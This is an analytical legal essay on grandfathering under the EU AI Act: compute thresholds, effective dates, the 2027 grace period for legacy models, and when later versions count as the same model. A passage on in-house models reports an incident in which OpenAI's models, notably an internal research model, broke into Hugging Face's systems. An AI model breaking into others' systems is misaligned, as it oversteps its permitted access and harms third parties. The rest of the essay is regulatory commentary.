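# Grandfathering and release timing around the effective dates of AI compute thresholds

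## Compute thresholds, effective dates and the ways a law can treat existing models

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply large AI models, and the heaviest duties depend on how much computation was used in training. Some models are already on sale when such duties begin, so legislators have to decide how to treat them. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can competently do a wide range of tasks) released in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while providers of models released on or after that date have to comply from the day of release.

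Suppose one company put Model A on the EU market on 26 July 2025, and another put Model B there on 9 August 2025. Each used 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations for training, enough to bring a model under the Act's extra safety duties. From the first day, Model B's provider owed technical documentation, a policy for complying with EU copyright law and a public summary of the training content. It also had to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms specific to the most advanced models), report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In addition, it had to notify the European Commission, whose *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gave companies still preparing a model of this size on 2 August two weeks from that day to do so. Model A's provider faces the same duties but has until 2027 to meet them.

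| Period | Model A, released 26 July 2025 | Model B, released 9 August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | Provider has time to prepare | Duties bind from release, but the Commission cannot yet fine |
| August 2026 to August 2027 | Provider still has time to prepare | Commission can demand information, test the model, order a recall and fine |
| From 2 August 2027 | Duties bind and the Commission can fine | No change |

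Model B was released two weeks after Model A, so its provider's legal duties begin two years earlier. The Commission could not fine any model provider before 2 August 2026, however, so Model B's provider risks a fine only one year sooner than Model A's.

### Training compute and the thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOPS, used in papers such as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), instead measures speed, as the number of these operations a chip or cluster of chips can perform per second.

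Developers can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware. For many large language models, the design-based estimate is close to 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. To estimate from the hardware, developers multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach and the number of seconds they run. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of that peak, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

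The smallest of the three compute thresholds that recur in the laws is 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission uses it as an indicative test of whether a model is general-purpose, provided that the model can also generate language, images or video. The Commission chose this number because training a model of one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. A model above the threshold can still fall outside the rules, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech. When the Commission's guidelines came out in July 2025, the technology news site The Stack reported a count of at least 201 models above the threshold.

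The Act itself sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has capabilities matching the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk. A provider can contest the presumption, but the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments.

American legislators have preferred a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists two measures that use it: a presidential executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, and California's SB 53, which requires transparency and incident reporting and carries penalties of up to $1 million. Models A and B, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would be subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties but fall well below California's threshold.

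Lawmakers worry about what models can do, but they set thresholds in training compute partly because it is easy to measure. It combines model size and dataset size in one number, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, calls it a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. A compute threshold also keeps the number of regulated companies small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for institutions to govern the most advanced AI, makes this a main argument for thresholds, on the grounds that only a few companies can afford such large training runs, and only once or twice a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more cautious and treats any workable threshold as a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

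The group is small but may grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that it had not committed to doing so. If the threshold does not change, each date in the law will matter to more companies.

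Developers allocate compute before a large training run starts, which is why the Act can require them to notify the Commission before training is complete. A company therefore knows, probably months ahead, whether its next model will exceed a threshold, and it can take that into account when it picks a release date.

Training itself has two broad stages. In pre-training, the developer runs the model through a very large body of data to build its general capabilities; in post-training, the developer refines the result, for example by fine-tuning it for conversation or for writing code. A company can repeat the second stage many times on the product of a single pre-training run and sell each result under a new name or number, so a law with a cut-off date needs some view on whether these are new models or new versions of an old one. (The Commission's view is that everything a provider develops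 from one large pre-training run is the same model.)

### Four dates

Press coverage and even official summaries tend to confuse four different dates. For general-purpose models under the AI Act, each date falls almost exactly a year after the one before.

- Entry into force, 1 August 2024. The text became law, but model providers did not yet owe anything under it.
- Application, 2 August 2025. The duties began to bind providers of newly released models.
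- Enforcement, 2 August 2026. The Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- End of the grace period, 2 August 2027. Providers of models released before the application date must have brought them into compliance.

The year between application and enforcement causes most of the trouble, because a duty without a fine can look optional. The European Commission wrote that the lack of enforcement during that year did not call into question whether the obligations applied. From 2 August 2025 it could already designate a model as posing systemic risk, or reject a provider's argument that its model did not. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office, the Commission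 department in charge, worked mainly through technical dialogues with companies. It expected these to intensify after August 2026 and kept its formal powers for cases where dialogue fell short.

When the enforcement powers arrived, the legal grace period for older models still had twelve months to run. The technology site The Next Web nevertheless ran the headline "The grace period is over" above Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The headline was fair only in the loose sense of a period of leniency. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) was more exact in using the word "enforceable". The 2027 date is easy to miss even in official material. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, has a graphic of milestones whose entry for 2 August 2027 concerns national test environments for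 AI and leaves out older models. The European Commission's web summary, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives all three later dates.

Legislators can also move some of these dates after the law is in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems (those for sensitive uses or for safety functions in regulated products). Those rules now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were originally due to apply on 2 August. It did not change the three dates for general-purpose models.

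### Five ways to treat what already exists

Grandfathering means exempting things that existed before a cut-off date from a new rule, either permanently or temporarily. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, for example, applies the word to the temporary two-year period for general-purpose models. A drafter can do more than choose whether to exempt existing models. Of the five rules below, three have real examples from the EU AI Act's *Article 111*, which deals with products already on the market. The examples of the other two, permanent exemption and lookback, are invented.

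| Transition rule | What happens to an existing product | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent exemption | The new duties never reach it | A law binds only models released after 1 January 2028, however long older ones stay on sale |
| Exemption until modified | The duties begin if someone changes it enough | A private company's high-risk AI system, already on the EU market, comes under the Act only after a significant change in design |
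| Grace period | The provider has a fixed time to comply | Providers of AI systems that generate images, sound, video or text, released before 2 August 2026, had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial |
| Immediate coverage | The duties bind old and new products on the same day | The EU's bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, include systems already in use |
| Lookback | The exemption stops at a date before the law applies, so recent releases lose it | A law that applies from 1 January 2028 spares only models released before 1 January 2027 |

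A lookback date changes which models a law covers but not when its duties start, so the law does not penalize anyone for what they did before it applied.

Drafters can also combine these rules. High-risk systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Postponing a rule can also exempt more products if the cut-off moves with it. The original text exempted high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment tied the cut-off to the day the high-risk rules apply, and postponed that day. Under the original wording, the Act would have covered a high-risk system first sold in October 2026 from the date of sale. Under the amended wording, that system is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it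 is intended for use by a public authority.

### Early release and relabelling

Any rule that treats older models more leniently gives developers some incentive to have a model that qualifies as older. Covering existing models immediately creates no such incentive. A permanent exemption creates the strongest one, while a grace period creates one that weakens as the final deadline approaches. Developers can respond with two strategies, both of which Model B can illustrate.

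Its provider might have hurried and put the model on the EU market on 1 August 2025 instead of 9 August. This is early release, which means bringing a release forward so that it falls before a cut-off date. A release date just before a deadline does not show that anybody moved it, since companies release models in July for various commercial reasons.

Alternatively, the provider might have kept to 9 August and presented Model B as an update to something it had released in the spring. If Model B is in substance a new model, this is relabelling, intended to claim the older model's release date. Whether it can work depends on how the law distinguishes a new model from a new version. A developer that fine-tunes last year's model and calls the result a version of that model is describing it accurately, not relabelling it, even if a generous rule gives the result the older model's grace period.

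Besides these two strategies based on dates, developers can avoid a compute threshold by staying below it. Had Model B's provider stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the presumption of systemic risk would not have applied before or after August 2025. The EU's counting method leaves a little room near the threshold, because the Commission accepts estimates that providers judge accurate to within 30 per cent, so an honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 could correspond to a true figure of almost 1.2 × 10^25. Developers can also get more capability out of less counted compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) credits Pistillo and Villalobos with identifying four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more computation when the model is answering questions. None of the current threshold laws count computation spent answering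 questions.

A regulator who suspects that companies are training models just under 10^25 FLOP can lower the threshold or count more kinds of computation, but neither change would affect a model that openly exceeds the threshold and is exempt because of its release date.

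## What the EU grace period defers and what puts a model inside it

Model A's provider gets extra time under Article 111(3) of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 ("legacy models"). The wording leaves some room for argument about what a provider may put off, and more about which models qualify.

### Article 111(3), phrase by phrase

The sentence opens with "Providers of general-purpose AI models", so the duty to comply falls on companies, but the extra time applies only to particular models. A developer with one model from May 2025 and another from October 2025 has until 2027 for the May model and no extra time for the October one. In practice the work overlaps, because the European Commission lets a provider write a single copyright policy and apply it to all its models. A developer that wrote one for its October model has probably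 done most of that work for the May model too.

The next phrase, "that have been placed on the market", is a technical term for first supplying a product in the EU. Most of the hard cases below concern this phrase.

The Act's cut-off is "before 2 August 2025", so a model released on 2 August is not a legacy model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines mostly contrast models released before 2 August with models released after it, which leaves out models released on the day itself.

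Under the EU AI Act, providers of models in the grace period "shall take the necessary steps in order to comply" by August 2027. On a strict reading, they must already be working towards compliance, and that date is the deadline for finishing. The Act covers older high-risk systems "only if" their design changes significantly, but the paragraph on models contains no such exemption.

That reading has little practical effect. The article sets no milestones before August 2027 and does not require progress reports, so the Commission would have no benchmark for judging an idle provider. Legislators used the same wording for two other deadlines in Article 111, for high-risk systems intended for public authorities and for marking AI-generated content, which suggests that it is standard drafting. In its FAQ on the guidelines, the Commission simply writes that these providers must comply by 2 August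 2027. A provider that starts in the spring of 2027 and finishes in July has probably done everything the law requires, but waiting is risky because it would have to reconstruct records of a training run that might by then be three or four years old.

The provider must comply with "the obligations laid down in this Regulation", a phrase broad enough to include notifying the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP. Read literally, it might also include duties for products built on the model, but the other paragraphs of the article set separate transition rules for AI systems. A company that runs a chatbot on a legacy model therefore cannot use the model's 2027 date to postpone marking the chatbot's output.

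The last phrase is "by 2 August 2027". The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change this date, because its entry for Article 111 only replaces paragraph 2 and adds a paragraph 4. In a copy of the amended EU AI Act that the publisher checked against the official consolidated text, paragraph 3 has the same wording as before, including both dates.

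### The deferred duties

The table lists the duties a provider can defer for a legacy model. The last column matters because providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of these duties anyway, so they have less to defer.

| Duty | What the provider has to do | Open-source model without systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation | Record the model's design, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and give this to the AI Office on request | Exempt |
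| Information for companies that build on the model | Explain intended tasks, technical requirements, inputs and outputs, and training data, without waiting for a request | Exempt |
| Copyright policy | Identify and respect copyright holders' reservations of rights | Owed |
| Training-content summary | Publish an account of the training data on the Commission's mandatory template | Owed |
| EU representative | Appoint one, if the provider is based outside the EU | Exempt |
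| Systemic-risk duties, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware | Not applicable |

The exemptions in the last column cover fewer models than the everyday meaning of "open" suggests. According to the European Commission, the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence that forbids commercial use, or requires permission above a certain number of users, does not qualify. Providers of some models that anyone can download therefore face the full set of duties and have more to gain from the grace period.

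Outsiders are most likely to notice the missing training-content summary. In it, the European Commission requires providers to name the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) they used, give the period of collection and list the top 10 per cent of the domains they collected from. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers must also disclose whether they trained on data from their own users. A newspaper should have been able to check on the day of release whether its website was a major source for Model B, but it may have to wait until August 2027 to check the same for Model A.

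Deferring the systemic-risk duties affects protection as well as paperwork. The AI Office counts the theft of a model's parameters among the serious incidents that a provider must report. If someone stole Model A's parameters in early 2027, its provider would not yet have to report the theft under these provisions, whereas Model B's provider would have to report such a theft without undue delay. A provider of a legacy model can meet these duties voluntarily, and one that also has newer models on the market needs most of the same processes anyway.

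A provider outside the EU must appoint an EU representative before placing a model on the market. That is impossible for a legacy model, which is already on the market. For these models, the rule can only sensibly mean that the representative must be in place by 2 August 2027.

### Relief that does not expire

The European Commission's guidelines also reduce what providers of legacy models must do when the deadline comes, and this relief has no end date.

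A developer that collected web pages in 2023 and ignored some publishers' refusals cannot go back and respect them. It could only retrain the model without the material or try to remove the material's influence from the finished model, which is called unlearning. The Commission does not require either where it is not possible for past actions, where some information about the training data is no longer available, or where retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its training-content summary.

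The European Commission says in its published answers that a provider may leave gaps in the summary only if it could not supply the information "despite best efforts". This gives providers a reason to act well before 2027, however "necessary steps" is interpreted. A company that deleted its data records in 2026, knowing that a summary was due the following year, would have trouble claiming best efforts.

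The extent of the relief depends on what the Commission will accept as impossible. If it meant technical impossibility, the first condition would excuse hardly anybody, because a company with enough money can nearly always retrain a model. The Commission presumably meant something closer to unreasonable cost, but it gave no figure or test for that. The guidelines can also be read to excuse a provider from retraining merely because it lacks information about its data, which would reward poor record-keeping. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, lists the three conditions as alternatives, so any one of them would be enough.

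Whatever the exact scope, a legacy model can stay on sale after August 2027 with gaps in its documentation that the Commission would not accept for a newer model, so a small part of the grace period is in effect a permanent exemption.

The Commission's guidelines do not affect EU laws other than the AI Act, including those on liability, so a publisher can still sue over a legacy model under copyright law. The guidelines are also not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act.

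### The year of duties without fines

The Commission could not fine Model B's provider for the first year, although the provider already owed every duty in the table. Officials also promised to be patient during that year.

The European Commission made its clearest promise to companies that signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the duties. If they did not implement all their commitments immediately, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and would not consider the commitments broken. The AI Office invited all providers to contact it if they expected difficulties. It promised "particular consideration" to companies that had not released a model with systemic risk before 2 August 2025, so that they could get their models to market on time. These companies had no such model for the grace period to cover, so the promise offset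 some of the advantage that the period gave to established developers. The Commission also said it would allow for the immaturity of outside model evaluators, whose methods might be inconsistent at first.

The fines start from a provider's position in August 2026. The European Commission wrote that from 2 August 2026 it would enforce with fines against providers who were "not fully compliant on that date". This suggests that a company which missed its duties in the autumn of 2025 but caught up by the following July had little to fear. (Taken alone, the phrase would also catch Model A's provider, which did not need to be compliant in August 2026. The Commission cannot have meant that, since it repeats the 2027 deadline a few paragraphs earlier.)

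Fines are capped at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15 per cent of it, and one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to Stan, a provider can also be fined just for refusing a request for information.

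Law firms advised clients not to delay compliance during the first year. DLA Piper (2025) noted that it was uncertain how authorities would enforce the Act's penalties in practice. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* still advised companies to comply immediately, because Steptoe expected the AI Office to later consider whether they had made their best efforts by the August 2025 deadline.

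Private lawsuits were another possible risk in that year, but the notes by Steptoe and Mayer Brown covered only enforcement by the Commission, so they are not evidence that lawyers were widely worried about private claims. The Commission insisted that the duties applied from 2 August 2025, so a claimant could have argued that Model B's provider was already breaking the law, but could not have argued this against Model A's provider. It is much less clear that a national court would have let a private party rely on these duties, because the Act gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce them against model providers. A copyright holder had a more obvious route, since it could sue either provider under copyright law regardless of release dates.

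The Commission could not enforce the duties in that first year, so the main advantages for Model A's provider are the extra year without fines and the lasting relief for its training data.

### Placing on the market

To qualify, a model must have been placed on the EU market by the end of 1 August 2025. The Act defines this as the first time anyone makes the model available in the EU, which means supplying it there for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity. A free service can count.

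The definition does not require any minimum number of users, any public announcement or any particular channel. The European Commission gives a long list of channels that count:

- access through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model
- download from a public repository, or inclusion in a software library
- a cloud computing service
- a physical copy, or a copy installed on a customer's own machines
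- a chatbot on the web or an app in an app store that contains the model

The first use of any one of these channels in the EU sets the date. If a company ran a model only inside its own chatbot from June 2025 and opened an API in October, the model's date is June 2025. The Act's preamble states that a provider that builds its own model into its own product places the model on the market along with the product. Legislators included this so that companies could not avoid the model duties by selling only finished products, but it also helps a company that wants to show an early date.

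### Releases abroad, previews and models kept in-house

Only release in the EU market counts. A model released in the United States on 10 July 2025 and opened to European customers on 15 September would not be a legacy model, even though it had been on sale for three weeks before the cut-off.

The answer can change if a customer brought the model to Europe before the company that made it did. Suppose an American app developer built the model into an app and put it on European app stores on 20 July. In the European Commission's view, the model reached the EU market together with the app, and the company that made the model is its provider unless it had clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU. A company that had not yet launched in Europe, but had not ruled it out in this way, may therefore have a legacy model because of its customer's app.

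If the company had forbidden use of its model in the EU, the app developer becomes the provider instead. The company could still argue in September that its model had been on the EU market since July, because Article 111(3) does not specify who must have placed it there. But it would be relying on a use it had forbidden, and the Commission seems unlikely to be sympathetic.

It is less clear whether a limited preview places a model on the market. A company that gave twenty selected European businesses paid access in July 2025 had very probably done so. The Commission treats a model as placed when its developer first makes it available to another company in the EU that builds on it, even if the developer does not offer it to everyone. Free access can also count if it is part of a commercial activity. A preview that gives outside specialists access only to look for faults is less likely to count,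 because they are helping to develop the model, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

EU guidance on ordinary software supports this distinction. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), published as a draft in March, interprets a separate EU law on the security of software and connected devices. It does not treat unfinished code that a developer shares for testing or review as being on the market, because the manufacturing phase is not complete. It is harder to say when manufacturing is complete for an AI model, since companies keep training models after release and sometimes keep the word "preview" on products with many paying customers. The label probably matters less than whether customers were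 using the model for their own purposes.

A model that never leaves the company can also count as being on the market. The Commission's list ends with models used for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This would include a model that a company uses to decide on European customers' complaints, but apparently not one that researchers use only for experiments.

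Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act. The paper starts from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

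The broad reading brings more in-house models under the Act, but it also creates more legacy models that qualify for the grace period, because a model used internally before 2 August 2025 can count as already on the market. A company that released a model in October 2025 might say that it had been running part of its European service on that model since June, and claim the 2027 deadline. The company would presumably have to show from its own records that the internal use was essential to the service, which outsiders would find difficult to check.

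A model that was fully trained but unreleased on 2 August 2025 is not a legacy model. The Commission specifically addressed providers who had trained a model, or were still training one, for release after that date. It gave them no extra time, but asked those who foresaw difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply.

The result is hard to justify for training data. Two companies could finish training in June 2025 on data they collected in 2023 and 2024, then release their models on different dates, one on 25 July and the other on 25 September. Neither can change how it collected the data, and both may have the same gaps in their records. Only the company that released in July can rely on the Commission's relief from retraining and unlearning. A rule based on when training ended would have treated the two alike, but regulators can usually observe a release more easily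 than the end of a training run.

### Whether each copy of a model counts separately

The discussion so far has been about when a model first reached the market, but EU product law normally applies this test to each item rather than to the type of product. The Commission's 2022 Blue Guide, a general handbook on EU product rules, takes this approach, and the UK government explains placing on the market to businesses in the same way. EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* (2026), guidance for makers of nonwoven fabrics, repeats the Blue Guide's parallel rule for making a product available.

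The approach works well for physical goods. If new safety rules for kettles apply from 1 January, a shop can keep selling a kettle that the manufacturer supplied in December. An identical kettle that leaves the factory in February must meet the new rules, however long the manufacturer has been making that type.

If every copy of an AI model counted as a separate product, almost nothing would be left of the grace period. Suppose a provider uploaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, in March 2025. The grace period would cover only the copies downloaded before 2 August 2025. The provider would have had to provide a training-content summary from the first download on or after that date, even though the model was supposed to have two more years. For a model behind an API, it is unclear what would count as the product, because the customer never receives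 a copy.

Software developers have run into the same problem under the Cyber Resilience Act. On a mailing list of the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organization, one participant rejected the idea that a program reaches the market only once, at its first download, and quoted the Blue Guide's rule about individual products.

In its draft guidance on that law, the European Commission kept the item-by-item principle but avoided its consequences with a legal fiction. Once software is finished and on offer, the Commission treats the manufacturer as having made a virtually infinite number of copies and placed them all on the market at once. In its example, a company first offers version 1.0.0 of a program on 1 January 2028. One customer buys a copy that day and another buys one on 15 January, but both copies count as placed on the market on 1 January. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience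 Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance of 27 July 2026, confirms that later downloads of the same version are not new placements.

This would suit model weights very well, but the Commission limited the guidance to the Cyber Resilience Act and only raised the possibility of later guidance on how that law fits with the AI Act. The draft also applies the fiction only to software that companies supply digitally. The ordinary rule still applies to a program on a USB stick, so it might also apply to a model sold as a physical copy.

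The better arguments come from the AI Act. Its duties apply to the model as a whole, and a provider cannot sensibly write one training-content summary for copies downloaded in July and another for identical copies downloaded in September. The European Commission also applies Article 111(3) to a legacy model throughout its lifecycle, which it takes to include the time when the model is on the market and in use. That would make no sense if each new download counted as a new product with its own date.

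Two points support the other side. First, the Commission wrote that its examples of placing a model on the market should be interpreted in line with the Blue Guide, which contains the item-by-item rule. Second, the European Parliament and Council explained in the preamble to their 2026 amendment of Article 111 that the decisive date is when the first unit of a given "type and model" reached the market, so later units of the same design also benefit. They tied this explanation to paragraph 2, which covers high-risk systems, and did not extend it to paragraph 3, which covers general-purpose models. A lawyer could argue from the omission that the ordinary rule still applies to general-purpose models.

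The omission is weak evidence. Legislators had a reason to clarify the rule for high-risk AI, which is often part of a physical product manufactured in units, but no comparable reason to clarify it for a model that exists as one set of weights. All copies of a model very likely count as placed on the market on its first release date, although this isn't explicit in any provision.

Continued downloads in 2026 therefore do not end an open-weight model's legacy status. From 2 August 2027, however, the provider has to comply for the model as a whole, no matter how old the copies in circulation are. For an open-source model without systemic risk, this means having a copyright policy and a training-content summary, which is not a heavy burden if the records still exist.

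Article 111(3) covers providers of models that "have been placed" on the market, and it has no exception for models withdrawn before the deadline. If a provider shut off an API in June 2027, nobody could use the model any longer, and the Commission might see little point in pursuing its documentation. But an open-weight model stays in use on other people's machines after the provider's files are taken down, so the reason to want its documentation is as strong as before. The Commission can request a recall from the market, but no provider can retrieve files that thousands of people have already copied. If a small laboratory has closed in the meantime, there may be no provider left to comply.

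### Token releases

The hardest case is a release that a company makes only to qualify for the grace period. Suppose that on 1 August 2025 Model B's provider had sold API access to a single customer in Lisbon, for a small fee and without announcing it, and then launched the model publicly in October. Would Model B have counted as a legacy model?

On the wording alone, a model supplied to one customer in the EU before the cutoff date probably qualifies for the grace period, because one customer is enough for a first supply and neither the price nor the lack of publicity matters. The definition's only real restriction is that the supply must take place "in the course of a commercial activity". The European Commission repeats these words in its guidelines without explaining how much activity they require, and adds that each case needs its own assessment.

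The Commission could still object that a sale to a friendly customer who never meant to use the model was not a commercial activity, or that the model was unfinished and the customer was in substance a tester. Both objections would probably fail if the customer had a genuine contract, built something on the model and kept paying for it, even if the company had chosen 1 August with the AI Act in mind. They would be much stronger if the company had given access to no one but its own subsidiary, or had put the model online for only an hour at midnight.

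The company would also need evidence of the release date. A public launch leaves announcements, press coverage and many users who can confirm the date, whereas a token release may leave only one contract and some server logs, all held by people who benefit from them. The logs would have to show which model the customer was using, because an early date helps the company only if the model it launched in October counts as the same one.

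## When a later version counts as the same model

The European Commission treats two releases as the same model if the provider developed both from the same large pre-training run. In the Lisbon example, a company that sold an early version in August and launched an improved one in October could rely on the August date, no matter how much it had fine-tuned the model in between. It could not rely on that date if it had trained the October model from scratch.

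### The lifecycle rule

Under paragraph 23 of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins when its large pre-training run begins. Everything that the provider, or someone working on its behalf, later develops from that run belongs to the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. The Commission chose this broad concept of a model because providers develop models continuously, using methods such as distillation (training one model on another's outputs), quantisation (storing the parameters less precisely) and merging the weights of several models, so it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

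Footnote 5 defines a large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds the model's general capabilities using a large amount of data. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning or other post-training may follow. The Commission gives no figure for "large".

A model's name, version number and capability do not affect the result of this test. A provider could double a model's scores on difficult benchmarks through post-training, and it could still count as the same model.

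Counting a later version as the same model does the public very little harm if the model was released after the cut-off. In paragraph 24, the European Commission requires providers to keep documentation up to date throughout a model's lifecycle and to assess systemic risks continuously. If Model B's provider improves it in 2026, the provider must document the changes and reassess the risks even if the improved version counts as the same model.

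Legacy models are different because their providers don't yet have duties that could carry over to later versions. In paragraph 109, the Commission quotes Article 111(3) and adds that the article covers legacy models "throughout their entire lifecycle", referring back to the section with the lifecycle rule. Together, the two paragraphs let a provider keep improving a legacy model until August 2027 without having to provide documentation or risk assessments for the improvements.

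### What changed between April and July 2025

Three months before the final guidelines, the AI Office proposed a stricter rule in section 3.1.2 of the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. A provider's own modifications would create a "distinct model" if they used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, for the duties that all providers owe, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, for the systemic-risk duties. Each limit was a third of the threshold for the corresponding duties. (The draft threshold for general-purpose models was 10^22 FLOP, which the Commission later raised to 10^23.) Smaller changes would have produced only a new "model version".

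The AI Office relied on recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which says that models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models". The recital does not specify how much modification makes a model new, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* presented the draft's compute limits as the answer.

The lower limit was less than 0.02 per cent of the compute used for a model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so almost any serious update to a model that large would have created a distinct model for documentation purposes. The same update could easily have fallen below the higher limit, in which case the model would have counted as new under one set of duties but not the other.

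In the final text, the European Commission kept the fraction but applied it only to third parties. Under paragraph 63, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The draft had measured that third against a fixed threshold. The Commission also added the lifecycle sentence in paragraph 109.

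The Commission did not explain in the guidelines why it dropped the limit for providers. The AI Office had warned that this part of the draft was especially likely to change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a side-by-side comparison of the draft and final texts, describes the final version as adding detail to the lifecycle concept, which is true but understates the effect on legacy models.

The AI Office also edited the relief from retraining and unlearning, which in April it had offered for models "already trained before 2 August 2025". The final wording refers to models placed on the market before that date, and under the lifecycle rule these include models that providers kept training afterwards. A provider might therefore claim the relief for data it added to a legacy model in 2026. I don't expect this claim to succeed, because the relief is for past actions that the provider cannot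 undo, and a company collecting data in 2026 had known the rules for at least a year.

### The argument that a provider's later releases stay legacy models

In August 2025 the law firm Clifford Chance considered what the final guidelines meant for providers that kept working on their legacy models. The argument in Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* has four steps, the third of which the firm leaves implicit:

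1. Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
2. Whatever a provider develops from a model's large pre-training run is still that model.
3. A model is placed on the market only once, when it first becomes available there, so releasing an improved version of a legacy model is not a new placing.
4. The provider therefore has until 2 August 2027 for the improved version as well.

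The first step is in the Act. The second is the Commission's interpretation, so it draws most of the objections. The third follows from the Act's definition of placing on the market. Clifford Chance was cautious about the conclusion, writing that the guidelines "lend weight" to the argument. It named a new large pre-training run as the exception and advised companies to weigh all the available guidance.

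The Commission itself applied the lifecycle definition to Article 111(3), in paragraph 109, though one could object that the definition had a different purpose. The Commission introduces it with recitals 114 and 115, which require providers to manage risks and keep models secure throughout the lifecycle, and Freshfields, another law firm, explains it the same way. A definition that keeps a provider responsible for its model after release need not also decide how long an exemption lasts. This objection could show that the Commission was wrong, but not that it meant something else. "This covers such models" could be read as referring to the duty to comply by 2027 and not to the extra time, but that reading seems strained because the sentence directly follows a quotation that contains both.

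A stronger objection is that Article 111(3) is an exception to the general starting date, and EU courts usually interpret exceptions narrowly. Read that way, the extra time would cover the model as it stood on 1 August 2025. Recital 97 supports this reading because it mentions models being fine-tuned into new ones without distinguishing between the original provider and anyone else. The Commission's final guidelines quote this part of the recital only in the section on third parties.

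Under the strictest form of the narrow interpretation, though, a provider that fixed a security flaw in a legacy model in September 2025 would have lost two years of preparation time, giving it a reason to leave the flaw alone. Courts also try not to interpret an exception so narrowly that it becomes useless, and few commercial models go two years without an update. These points justify protecting ordinary maintenance, but they are a much weaker reason to protect a release that used nearly as much new compute as the original. The April draft shows that the Commission could have distinguished between the two.

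Older high-risk systems come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. In its AI Act help desk answers, the European Commission (2025) attaches no such condition to older general-purpose models. Both sides can use this contrast. Legislators evidently knew how to end an exemption when a product changes, and they did not do so for models. But they had more need of such a condition for high-risk systems, most of which would otherwise be exempt permanently.

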